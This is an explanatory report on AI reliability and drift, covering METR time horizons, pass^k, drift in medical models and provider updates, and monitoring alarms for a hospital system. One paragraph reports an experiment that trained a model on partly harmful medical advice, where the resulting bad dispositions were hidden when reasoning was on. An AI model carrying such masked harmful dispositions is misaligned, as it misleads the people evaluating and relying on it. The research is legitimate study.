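On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. A user who needed it to succeed four times in five, instead of half the time, would have to give it tasks less than a tenth as long. The difference was smaller for earlier models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

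These estimates are very imprecise. METR's (2026) note on the method's limitations gives a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for the figure of 4 hours 49 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model could do some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its limit was. METR now warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable on that set of tasks.

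In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one of the judgment tasks, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

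### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation for how success falls with length in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). An AI agent, meaning a model that acts over many steps with tools, might be equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, where a minute is a minute of human work. A longer task has more steps, and any of them could end the attempt. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

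$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Under this hypothesis the 80% horizon is always about 0.32 of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, more than three times METR's figure. The two curves move further apart at higher rates of success:

| Success rate required | Constant chance of failure | METR's form of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 93 min | 27 min |
| 90% | 44 min | 7 min |
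| 99% | 4 min | 7 seconds |

(The last two rows extend each curve well beyond what METR has measured.)

Ord has since changed his mind because of Hamilton (2026), which fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to METR's data. Its extra parameter, $k$, is 1 if the chance of failure per minute is constant and less than 1 if that chance falls as the task goes on. $k$ was around 0.6 for AI agents and significantly below 1 for every model. Ord therefore concludes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents do worse on short tasks than his hypothesis predicts, and better on very long ones.

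The data are still consistent with a constant chance of failure within each task. Suppose the agent never fails on half of all tasks, while on the other half its chance of success halves every ten minutes. On average it succeeds at 75% of ten-minute tasks, 62.5% of twenty-minute tasks and 56% of thirty-minute tasks. The success rate falls by a sixth between ten and twenty minutes, but by only a tenth between twenty and thirty. The chance of failing in each additional ten minutes seems to fall as tasks get longer, but only because nearly all the remaining successes are on the easy tasks.

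*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this. Whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Claude Opus 4.5, the curve is compatible with a chance of failure that rises, falls or stays constant during each task. Zhao shows that repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish these possibilities. In his reanalysis of METR's original data, the results for five leading models count against a constant or falling chance of failure. On METR's newer tasks, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao lists several assumptions that can't be checked against the data, so Ord's first and second hypotheses both remain uncertain.

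Whoever is right, people choosing which tasks to hand over should know that a system that completes five-hour tasks half the time may still fail one half-hour task in five. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the stronger complaint that a graph based on 50% success doesn't address reliable performance. METR has a partial answer, because 80% horizons have grown about as fast as 50% ones, and it expects the same at higher success rates. If horizons double every four months, the 80% horizon would reach 4 hours 49 minutes about 14 months after the 50% horizon did. But Marcus is right that people can't use the headline figure to decide whether to leave a task unchecked.

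METR advises against reading its curves at high success rates. It notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need around 300 very different tasks of each length, the same number of faultless results that the rule of three requires. Almost none of the tasks could be faulty, because if 2% were broken, even a perfect system would score 98% and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

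Even the 80% figure comes from METR's fitted curve rather than a separate measurement. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so better performance on very long tasks can flatten it and lower a model's 80% horizon, even if the model does no worse on short tasks. Hamilton also objects that the curve predicts virtually no errors on easy tasks, though real systems still make a few. Ord notes that METR's curve and the Weibull fit the data about equally well, but one gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long as the other. A hospital that needs 99% reliability therefore shouldn't rely on either estimate.

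### Succeeding every time

A 50% success rate can mean that a system always completes half of its tasks, or that it completes each task half the time. METR found a mixture of the two in GPT-5's attempts at tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure that separates these possibilities. It is written pass^k and pronounced "pass hat k" by some researchers, and it is the chance that a system succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If the system's chance of success on task $i$ is $p_i$, and there are $N$ tasks, then

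$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,k}$$

Three systems that each succeed in half of their attempts can have very different scores:

| Chance of success on each task | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 100% on a third, 0% on a third, 50% on a third | 50% | 42% | 35% | 33% |
| 100% on half, 0% on half | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

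To estimate the measure, researchers run each task $n$ times, count the $c$ successes, and calculate the share of possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded. If four of six runs succeed, six of the fifteen possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate for two attempts is 40%.

Yao and colleagues tested agents that had to serve simulated customers while following a company's rules. GPT-4o, then one of the best models, completed fewer than half of the tasks. Given eight attempts at each retail task, it succeeded every time on fewer than a quarter of them. The model is now old, but counting the tasks an agent completes on every attempt remains useful where many people bring the same request. If the hospital's system booked appointments, eight patients who asked for the same kind of change would each expect it to work.

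Zhao cites an analysis that applies the measure to the data behind METR's horizons. For a model to have a 50% chance of succeeding in all four attempts, tasks had to be about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than for a 50% chance of succeeding in a single attempt. If the chance of failure were constant throughout each task, they would have had to be four times shorter. The models' attempts at the same task therefore agreed more often than a constant chance of failure would imply.

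High agreement helps the hospital handle failures, because staff can learn which bookings the system always fails and take them over. If the system failed at random, staff would have to check every booking, though retrying a failed one would often work.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat reliability as separate from average accuracy. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill, they define twelve measures of four properties. Consistency is how similar repeated runs are in their results, steps and resource use. Robustness compares accuracy under ordinary conditions with accuracy when a tool fails, data arrive in a different format or a user rephrases the request. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when users rephrase, the score is 0.75. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches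 its results. Safety depends on how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm that causes.

They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy had risen much more. Their overall score averages the first three properties but leaves out safety, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still have a good average. The hospital should set a separate limit on terrible mistakes for the same reason.

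Part of the slow improvement may come from the definition of consistency. On each task, a system that succeeds with frequency $p$ scores $(2p-1)^2$, which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A model that goes from never completing a task to completing it half the time therefore drops from 1 to 0, even though it has improved. The score is still informative for tasks the system usually gets right. It is 0.64 at 90% success and 0.96 at 99%. Because a model that always fails gets a perfect consistency score, comparisons between models should include accuracy as well.

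### Later versions and other users

A pass applies to the version tested. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and its maker has since released version 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the two on old examinations from Norway's screening programme. The old version gave the highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the new version gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, a second radiologist reads only examinations with that score, so the share of these cancers read by one radiologist would fall from about 13% to 6.5%.

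Despite that apparent improvement, the two versions gave the top score to almost the same share of interval cancers, 45.0% and 44.5%. Interval cancers were MASAI's main outcome, so the comparison gives little reason to expect better trial results from the new version. It also can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores. Replaying old examinations takes far less time than running a second trial, but it doesn't replace the two years of follow-up.

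The results also depend on the tasks and on who is using the system. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11% and its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, though neither model had changed. METR also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software tasks. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which real work often lacks, and this could explain the difference even if both sets of measurements are right.

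The performance of IDx-DR also depends on conditions. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, a later study of its everyday use, compared its results with an ophthalmologist's examination. Among patients with usable photographs, it did best on severe disease, with a sensitivity of 94.4% and a specificity of 90.5%. Every figure fell when the study included patients without usable photographs. A clinic whose staff take poorer photographs than the trial's operators did would have more such patients.

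The original trial found no significant differences in sensitivity between its ten practices, but it had too few patients to show that the system works equally well everywhere. It included 198 people with the disease, or about 20 per practice, so the margin around a sensitivity of 87% is about 15 percentage points for each practice. One practice could have had a much worse result without the researchers being able to tell. A hospital that buys a system because it passed a trial elsewhere should therefore set its own pass mark and grade its own cases before the nurse relies on the labels.

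## Drift observed in deployed systems

A system can pass a trial and later become less reliable because of changes in its inputs, its software, its users or the world. Several of these often change at once, so researchers find it much easier to show that performance has changed than to explain why.

### Changing patients and medical practice

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes a study by Davis and colleagues (2017) of models that estimate a hospital patient's risk of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The team built the models from the records of patients who entered US veterans' hospitals in 2003, using methods from logistic regression to neural networks. When they tested the models on patients up to 2012, all the models increasingly overestimated the risk.

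The models still ranked patients by risk about as well as before. Their c-statistic, the chance that a patient who develops the injury had a higher predicted risk than one who doesn't, stayed at roughly 0.75. But the predictions became too high. The share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, so a model that kept predicting 7.7% on average would have overestimated the risk by about a quarter. Patients also became older, and more had a history of cancer or diabetes. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, attribute the drift partly to the lower injury rate and partly to concept drift, here a change in how patients' characteristics related to their risk.

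How much this matters depends on how doctors use the model. A doctor who watched the ten patients with the highest predicted risk would have been little affected, but one who treated every patient with a predicted risk above 5% would increasingly have treated patients whose real risk was below 5%.

EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, became less accurate over time. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The average prediction was about 1.4 times the actual death rate at the start and 2.7 times at the end.

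EuroSCORE is a fixed formula, so its average prediction can rise only if the data recorded about patients change. By that measure patients became riskier, yet fewer of them died. Better surgery is a likely reason for the fall in deaths, but these figures don't prove it. Hospitals may also have started to record more of each patient's illnesses, which would raise the predictions even if patients were no sicker.

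Drift can also be slow. Guan and colleagues describe a study of 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland, in which models that predicted deaths in hospital stayed effective for over a year and then gradually got worse.

The COVID-19 pandemic changed the patient data that hospital AI systems received within weeks. The Epic Sepsis Model alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compares its alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients flagged per day rose from 9% (953 of 10,159) three weeks before that case to 21% (1,363 of 6,634) three weeks after.

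Part of the rise came from the smaller number of patients. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even if none of the absent patients would have set off an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be only 14%. The number of alerts also rose by 43%. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the university paused them in April 2020.

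Wong and colleagues did not check which patients had sepsis, so their figures don't show that the model became less accurate. Many of the extra alerts may have been right. But even correct alerts can overwhelm a busy ward, and many hospitals had designed their response to the alerts for bacterial sepsis, so that response may not suit patients with COVID-19. A hospital might need to change its alert threshold even if the model's accuracy stays the same, because each unnecessary alert does more harm when staff are short of time.

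Wong also led an external validation of the same model, published in 2021, in which it performed poorly at a new site. A model can do badly at a new hospital from its first day, so this result isn't evidence of drift. To show drift, researchers need measurements from the same place at different times.

### Models that nobody updates

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested how models' performance changes over time without retraining. They simulated deployment using old records rather than studying systems in real use. Their 32 datasets covered weather in Basel, waiting times at four hospital clinics, flight delays at 15 airports and the prices of 11 shares. They tried four standard types of model on each dataset, giving 128 combinations.

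In each simulation, they picked a date at random, trained a model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from some later time. They ran 20,000 simulations with different dates and gaps, and calculated the relative error

$$E = \frac{\text{mean squared error at the later time}}{\text{mean squared error at the time of training}}$$

Vela and colleagues report degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations, meaning that this relative error increased as the model got older. Their main text doesn't state how large an increase had to be to count, so the 91% may include small increases.

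How serious a given increase is depends on how good the model was at first. Vela and colleagues chose models whose initial $R^2$, the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for, was between 0.7 and 0.9. If the variation in outcomes stays the same, a model that starts at $R_0^2$ will later have

$$R^2 = 1 - E\,(1 - R_0^2)$$

When the error doubles, a model that started at 0.9 falls to 0.8 and is still good, while one that started at 0.7 falls to 0.4. For a label that is either right or wrong, the mean squared error is the error rate, so the referral system would reach a relative error of 2 when its accuracy fell from 95% to 90%, the hospital's threshold.

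On the weather data, a neural network was accurate for a year and then abruptly got much worse, while a simpler linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate for several years. Some models' median error stayed low while the gap between their better and worse predictions widened, so tracking only the median would have missed the problem. Errors in predicting flight delays and clinic waiting times rose and fell over the year, although the original data showed no obvious seasonal pattern. A hospital using a similar system might therefore mistake a temporary rise in errors over the winter for a permanent decline in accuracy.

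Vela and colleagues argue that changes in the data can't by themselves explain ageing, because two models can age very differently on the same data. The choice of model does matter a great deal, since it determines how much harm a change in the data does. But a fixed model's expected error can't change unless something about the cases changes, so the data must have changed in some way, even where the daily averages looked steady.

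### Services that their providers change

A hospital that rents access to a language model is also affected by changes the provider makes to it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models are long out of date, but the argument over the results shows how easily a test can misrepresent drift.

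The first version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* tested whether GPT-4 could tell if each of 500 numbers was prime. The model was right 97.6% of the time in March 2023 and 2.4% of the time that June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* described this as a complete reversal in apparent accuracy.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that all 500 numbers were prime. When they tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but they saw no evidence that it had lost an ability. They explained that a model acquires its abilities during a long and expensive first stage of training, and that developers then regularly adjust its behaviour with cheaper training.

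Chen and colleagues' revised paper adds 500 composite numbers and a second test, in which the models had to count "happy" numbers. Whether a number is happy depends on the squares of its digits.

| Accuracy | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting happy numbers | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |

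In June, GPT-4 called nearly 99% of the numbers composite, so its accuracy was 51.1% mostly because half of them were composite. It would have scored almost 100% on a test with only composite numbers.

The March figure of 84% seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who thought all four versions were equally bad. The choice of composites may explain the difference. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the range 1,000 to 20,000, where about 95% of composites have a factor below 30. Narayanan and Kapoor left those out because the model could have spotted many of them from the last digit. The March version could well have recognised most composites with small factors but hardly any of the rest.

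GPT-4's response to instructions had also changed. When asked to think step by step, it wrote 638 characters on average in March and about 4 in June. The instruction raised its accuracy on primes by 24 percentage points in March but made almost no difference in June. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such a change can affect users much as a lost ability would. For trust, this effect seems more important than whether the model lost the ability, because the system and its user together can become less reliable even if a different instruction would still produce the right answer.

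Customers could have kept using the March version, because OpenAI offered both versions under separate names, but it kept old versions available for only a few months.

### Faults that the provider's tests missed

A service can also get worse without anybody intending to change the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that lowered the quality of its Claude models in August and September 2025. The first began on August 5 and sent some requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests until a routine change on August 29 increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

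The other two faults began on August 25 and 26. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or put obvious errors into code. The other came from a flaw that an earlier workaround had hidden, and it sometimes made the software discard the most likely next word.

A customer who graded 50 answers a week would have seen a misdirected request about once every two and a half weeks at the original rate. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's later requests were likely to go there too, so a few people could get many poor answers while most noticed nothing. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic had trouble telling their complaints from the usual ones. Its own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic corrected the first fault on September 4, a month after it began.

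Something similar happened in spring 2026, but this time the faults were in the product built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that on March 4 the company reduced how much its models reasoned by default in Claude Code, a programming tool, because long delays had made the program seem frozen. On March 26 it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had found no drop in performance from this instruction, but one evaluation later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic had reversed all three changes by April 20.

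Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* reported that Stella Laurenzo of the chip maker AMD analysed thousands of sessions before Anthropic gave its explanation, and concluded that the model had been reasoning less deeply since the start of the year. If she was right about the date, the three changes can't fully explain the decline, because the first came in March. Other users cited falling benchmark scores, but the researcher Paul Calcraft replied that those scores came from different sets of tests and that he saw only limited differences where the tests overlapped.

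Anthropic was reporting on problems with its own product, and outsiders can't check most of the details. Still, its accounts show that ordinary tests can miss a decline that users notice.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives another reason to treat a reasoning setting as part of the system. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, the model's answers to questions about its own interests and harmful requests looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Kaplan caused this drift deliberately, so the experiment can't show how often it happens in commercial services.

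### Audits under the same name

Two tests of a service under the same name may not test the same model. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models from five providers decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. He repeated this audit three times over 13 months, with 248,400 requests in all.

A year after the first audit, providers had retired two of its four models and withdrawn a third from the route the audit had used to reach it. The fourth had the same name but a different pattern of bias. It still gave more money to founders from elite universities, but the advantage was only about four fifths as large. The replacement models also favoured those founders, to different degrees. The audit measured bias rather than accuracy, but the hospital's estimate of how often its labels are right could become outdated in the same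 way.

Facchini distinguishes two kinds of drift. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but changes how it runs, for example through its safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or withdraws the model. The faults at Anthropic fit the description of version drift. He found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, in documents they could edit at any time.

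Outsiders can rarely tell which kind of drift has occurred. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list of which version each general name currently referred to. DeepSeek, for instance, had used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions since May 2024. None of the nine companies gave outsiders enough information to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the published safety evaluation.

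Even a dated version of a model may not guarantee stable results. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment with a dated version of GPT-4o. A measure of the evaluator's influence on an AI agent averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. This seems too strong, because the zeros might also come from a fault in the experiment's software, even though the researchers checked that the procedure and the model's name were the same.

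Users of openly published models can see when a new release arrives, but a score from an earlier release may not apply to it. *The Moving Target* (2026) tested successive releases of four such model lines on 200 questions about trustworthiness. Scores rose or fell by an average of 6 to 9 percentage points between consecutive releases. These results are descriptive, with no formal claim of statistical significance.

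An apparent change may also be noise. Language models can answer the same question differently on the same day, so Kaplan argues that researchers should first compare two samples from an unchanged model, but few do. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 chose a different answer to 25.5% of radiology exam questions when researchers repeated them months later. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers would have changed an hour later. In Chen and colleagues' work, repeated runs of the same version gave different answers 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. If the rate was similar for the radiology questions, most of the 25.5% would be real change. But changed answers needn't be worse, since a model might correct as many old mistakes as it adds new ones.

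### Changing users

Doctors' performance may change too. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks inside the bowel for growths that could become cancer. A 2025 study found that after clinics introduced AI to help find these growths, doctors' detection rate in examinations without AI fell. One explanation is that they had come to depend on the system and lost some of their skill.

The study was observational and didn't assign doctors at random to work with AI, so other explanations are possible. The patients they examined without AI may have differed before and after they started using it. In a made-up example, doctors always find growths in 40% of high-risk patients and 20% of low-risk ones. If high-risk patients made up half of the unaided examinations before the change and a quarter afterwards, the detection rate would fall from 30% to 25% with no loss of skill. Adjusting for known differences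 between patients would help, but unrecorded differences could still affect the result.

The result also concerns doctors working without AI. Doctors using AI may have found more growths than before, and the result doesn't show that their patients were worse off. But if doctors did lose skill, they would be less able to notice the system's errors or to work without it when it failed.

Users' expectations can also change. In 2023 many people were convinced that GPT-4 had become worse. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a popular explanation among sceptics that people notice more of a system's limitations as they use it more. Complaints can then increase while the system stays the same. In the two Claude cases, however, at least some of the complaints were justified. A rise in complaints is therefore a reason to look for a fault, but it can't measure its size.

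When people act on a model's output, they can change the outcomes later used to judge the model. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* makes this point about T-MACS, a model that helps emergency doctors diagnose heart problems. Using T-MACS changes which patients doctors see and how those patients' symptoms relate to their outcomes.

Suppose the hospital marks 100 letters "urgent", and 50 of those patients would become seriously ill if they waited. Early appointments prevent 30 of those illnesses, so 20 patients still become ill. If the hospital counted a label as right only when the patient became ill, it would conclude that 20% of the labels were right instead of 50%, and better treatment would lower that figure further. The clinician avoids this problem by judging each label against the letter's contents.

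### What records can establish about the cause

A record of accuracy over time can show that something changed and roughly when. To find the cause, the hospital has to compare cases that differ in only one respect. It can begin with the inputs. Suppose letters of kind $g$ make up a share $w_g$ of the total and the system labels a share $a_g$ of them correctly. If these become $w_g'$ and $a_g'$, the change in overall accuracy is

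$$\sum_g (w_g' - w_g)\,a_g \;+\; \sum_g w_g'\,(a_g' - a_g)$$

The first sum is the effect of receiving a different mix of letters, and the second is the effect of doing better or worse on letters of the same kind.

For example, if a tenth of the letters are handwritten, and the system gets 60% of those and 98.9% of the rest right, its accuracy is 95%. If the handwritten share doubled, accuracy would fall to 91.1%, even though the system handled each kind of letter as well as before. If the hospital measured 90%, the change in the mix would account for 3.9 of the 5 points lost. The other 1.1 points might have another cause or be due to chance, since 200 grades a month are too few to reliably detect a change that small.

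The hospital can investigate the other kinds of change with further comparisons:

| Comparison | What a clear difference suggests |
|---|---|
| The system labels old letters again | The system changed |
| The clinician grades old letters again, without seeing her first grades | The right answers changed, or her standards did |
| The nurse's decisions against the system's labels, before and after | The nurse uses the labels differently |

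These comparisons have limits. The hospital can sort letters only by features it has recorded, so an unnoticed change in the inputs will look like a change in the system's accuracy. Running old letters again shows whether the system's answers changed, but not which part of the service caused the change. If the supplier has withdrawn the old version, the hospital can compare new answers only with the ones it saved, as Facchini had to do with his first audit.

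Providers can test possible causes directly because they control the software. When Anthropic investigated the shorter answers in Claude Code, it removed lines from the instructions to see how each affected performance. An experiment like this is much better evidence of a cause than the date complaints began. The hospital can run a small experiment too. If an update and the first letters from a new clinic arrive in the same week, the accuracy record can't separate their effects, but the hospital could run that week's letters through both versions before the supplier withdraws the old one.

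## From monitoring to a decision about trust

Once the nurse relies on the labels, the hospital depends on the clinician's 50 grades a week to notice if the system gets worse. The hospital needs a rule for when those grades should trigger an alarm, and a plan for responding to it.

### A weekly alarm

One simple rule is to take each week by itself and raise an alarm when the clinician finds seven or more errors among the 50 labels. If $q$ is the system's error rate, the chance of an alarm in any week is

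$$a = \sum_{x=7}^{50}\binom{50}{x}\,q^x(1-q)^{50-x}$$

and the average wait for one is $1/a$ weeks. At 95% accuracy $a$ is about 1.2%, so the hospital gets a false alarm about once in 85 weeks. If accuracy falls to 90%, $a$ rises to 23% and the alarm comes after about four weeks on average. If accuracy falls to 80%, the average wait is little more than one week.

Changing the limit by a single error makes a large difference:

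| Errors needed for an alarm | False alarms at 95% accuracy | Average wait after a fall to 90% | Average wait after a fall to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Once in 26 weeks | 2.6 weeks | 1.1 weeks |
| 7 | Once in 85 weeks | 4.4 weeks | 1.1 weeks |
| 8 | Once in 314 weeks | 8.2 weeks | 1.2 weeks |

These waits are the detection delay, the time between a fall in reliability and the alarm. They are averages, and with a limit of seven, nearly a tenth of falls to 90% would go unnoticed for more than nine weeks. Small falls can also do as much harm as large ones, because they go undetected for longer. The hospital receives about 230 letters a week, and at that rate a fall to 90% adds about 50 wrong labels on average before the alarm, while a fall to 80% adds about 39.

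If the system began to label every letter "routine", it would miss every urgent patient but still be right 95% of the time, so the rule would set off no more alarms than before. The hospital therefore needs a second alarm, for example one that goes off when the system has missed two or more urgent letters in the week's sample. At the usual accuracy, this would happen about once in 140 weeks. If the system missed every urgent letter, the alarm would go off after a week and a half on average.

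### Adding up small excesses

The weekly rule uses only the current week's errors. Six errors a week for three weeks in a row would raise no alarm, even though a 95% accurate system has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of making 18 or more errors in 150 letters.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is a method from factory quality control that corrects this. If $x_t$ is the number of errors in week $t$, the hospital keeps a running total

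$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 4)$$

and raises an alarm when the total reaches 4. The clinician expects 2.5 errors a week at 95% accuracy and 5 at 90%, so subtracting 4 makes the total tend to fall in the first case and rise in the second. Weeks with six, five and five errors would take it to 2, 3 and then 4, and so raise an alarm that the weekly rule would have missed.

With these figures, false alarms come about once in 154 weeks instead of once in 85. The average wait after a fall to 90% is slightly shorter, at 4.1 weeks, and the wait after a fall to 80% is slightly longer, at 1.2 weeks. The chart also gives a rough date for the start of the trouble, which is the last week in which the total was zero.

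To choose the 4, the hospital had to decide how large a drop it wanted to detect. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) doesn't require that decision. Like Mazzetto and Upfal's method, it adjusts its window to the data. It compares older results with newer ones at every possible dividing point, and discards the older results when the gap is larger than chance would explain.

Because ADWIN makes so many comparisons, it must allow a wide margin for chance. With 200 results in each part and a 5% allowance for false alarms, its basic formula requires a gap of about 23 percentage points between the parts before it signals a change. Detecting a five-point fall would take about 5,500 results in each part, and the clinician takes two years to grade that many. ADWIN suits a service that receives the correct answers for thousands of outputs a day, but the hospital would do better with the CUSUM.

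### Why repeating an ordinary test misleads

The hospital might instead run a standard significance test every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. But over a year of 52 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{52}$, or 93%.

Repeatedly testing all the grades so far, instead of only the latest week's, still produces too many false alarms. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulated 1,000 series of results whose true average never changed. An ordinary test with a 10% chance of a false alarm kept to that rate when they applied it once to each series. When they repeated it as results came in, the share of series with a false alarm soon rose well above 10%. People can correct for this by dividing the 10% among all the planned tests, but because the tests share most of their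 data, the correction is too strict and real changes take longer to detect.

Sequential tests avoid the problem because they allow for repeated looks from the start. A simple version works like a series of bets. The hospital starts with an imaginary stake of 1, doubles it for each wrong label, and multiplies it by 0.90/0.95 for each right one. If the system is 95% accurate, the bets are fair, because

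$$0.05 \times 2 + 0.95 \times \frac{0.90}{0.95} = 1$$

Someone who makes only fair bets has at most a one in 20 chance of ever multiplying their stake by 20, however long they play. The hospital can therefore check the stake after every letter and raise an alarm if it reaches 20 times its starting value, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the system was only 90% accurate from the start, the alarm would come after a little over three weeks on average.

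Podkopaev and Ramdas's test is more general. It doesn't require anyone to know how the errors are distributed, and it gives an alarm only for changes that do enough harm. Let $U$ be an upper limit on the system's original error rate, $L_t$ a lower limit on its error rate since deployment, and $\varepsilon$ the increase that users will tolerate. The test raises an alarm when

$$L_t > U + \varepsilon$$

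One test of the alarm used a network that reads handwritten digits, with images in batches of 50 and a tolerance of a ten-point rise in errors. Blurring the images or drawing a zigzag over them didn't consistently set off the alarm. Moving the digits sideways did, although a person would probably find that change the least confusing.

Both tests are slow to detect a decline that follows a long good record. After a year at 95% accuracy, the hospital's imaginary stake would have shrunk to almost nothing, so if accuracy then fell to 90%, the stake would take about ten months to reach 20. When accuracy drifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas's test applies to the average error rate since monitoring began, so early successes offset later failures, as they do under Frise's Historical Reliability.

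The hospital can fix its own version by never letting the stake fall below 1. This turns the test into a CUSUM that subtracts 3.6 errors a week instead of 4. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a more general remedy, which is to start a new test at regular intervals and raise an alarm when any of them does. If the hospital started one each week, each with a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, it would wait at least 100 weeks on average for a false alarm. It would lose the guarantee that a false alarm is unlikely ever to happen, but that seems acceptable for a system that runs for years.

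### Estimates without graded outputs

Many organisations can't grade outputs quickly, or at all. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, explains that people often watch for changes in a system's inputs and outputs because they don't have the right answers to compare the outputs with. The hospital could do this without the clinician by tracking how many letters the system marks "urgent".

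Suppose the share of letters that the system labels "urgent" rises from its usual 9.5% to 18.5%. One explanation is that 15% of letters are now urgent instead of 5%, perhaps because of an epidemic, and the system handles each kind of letter as well as before. It is then still 95% accurate, and 77% of its "urgent" labels are right. Another explanation is that a new clinic words its routine letters in an alarming way. If 5% of letters are still urgent and the system catches as many of them as before, its accuracy has fallen to 86% and only 26% of its "urgent" labels are right.

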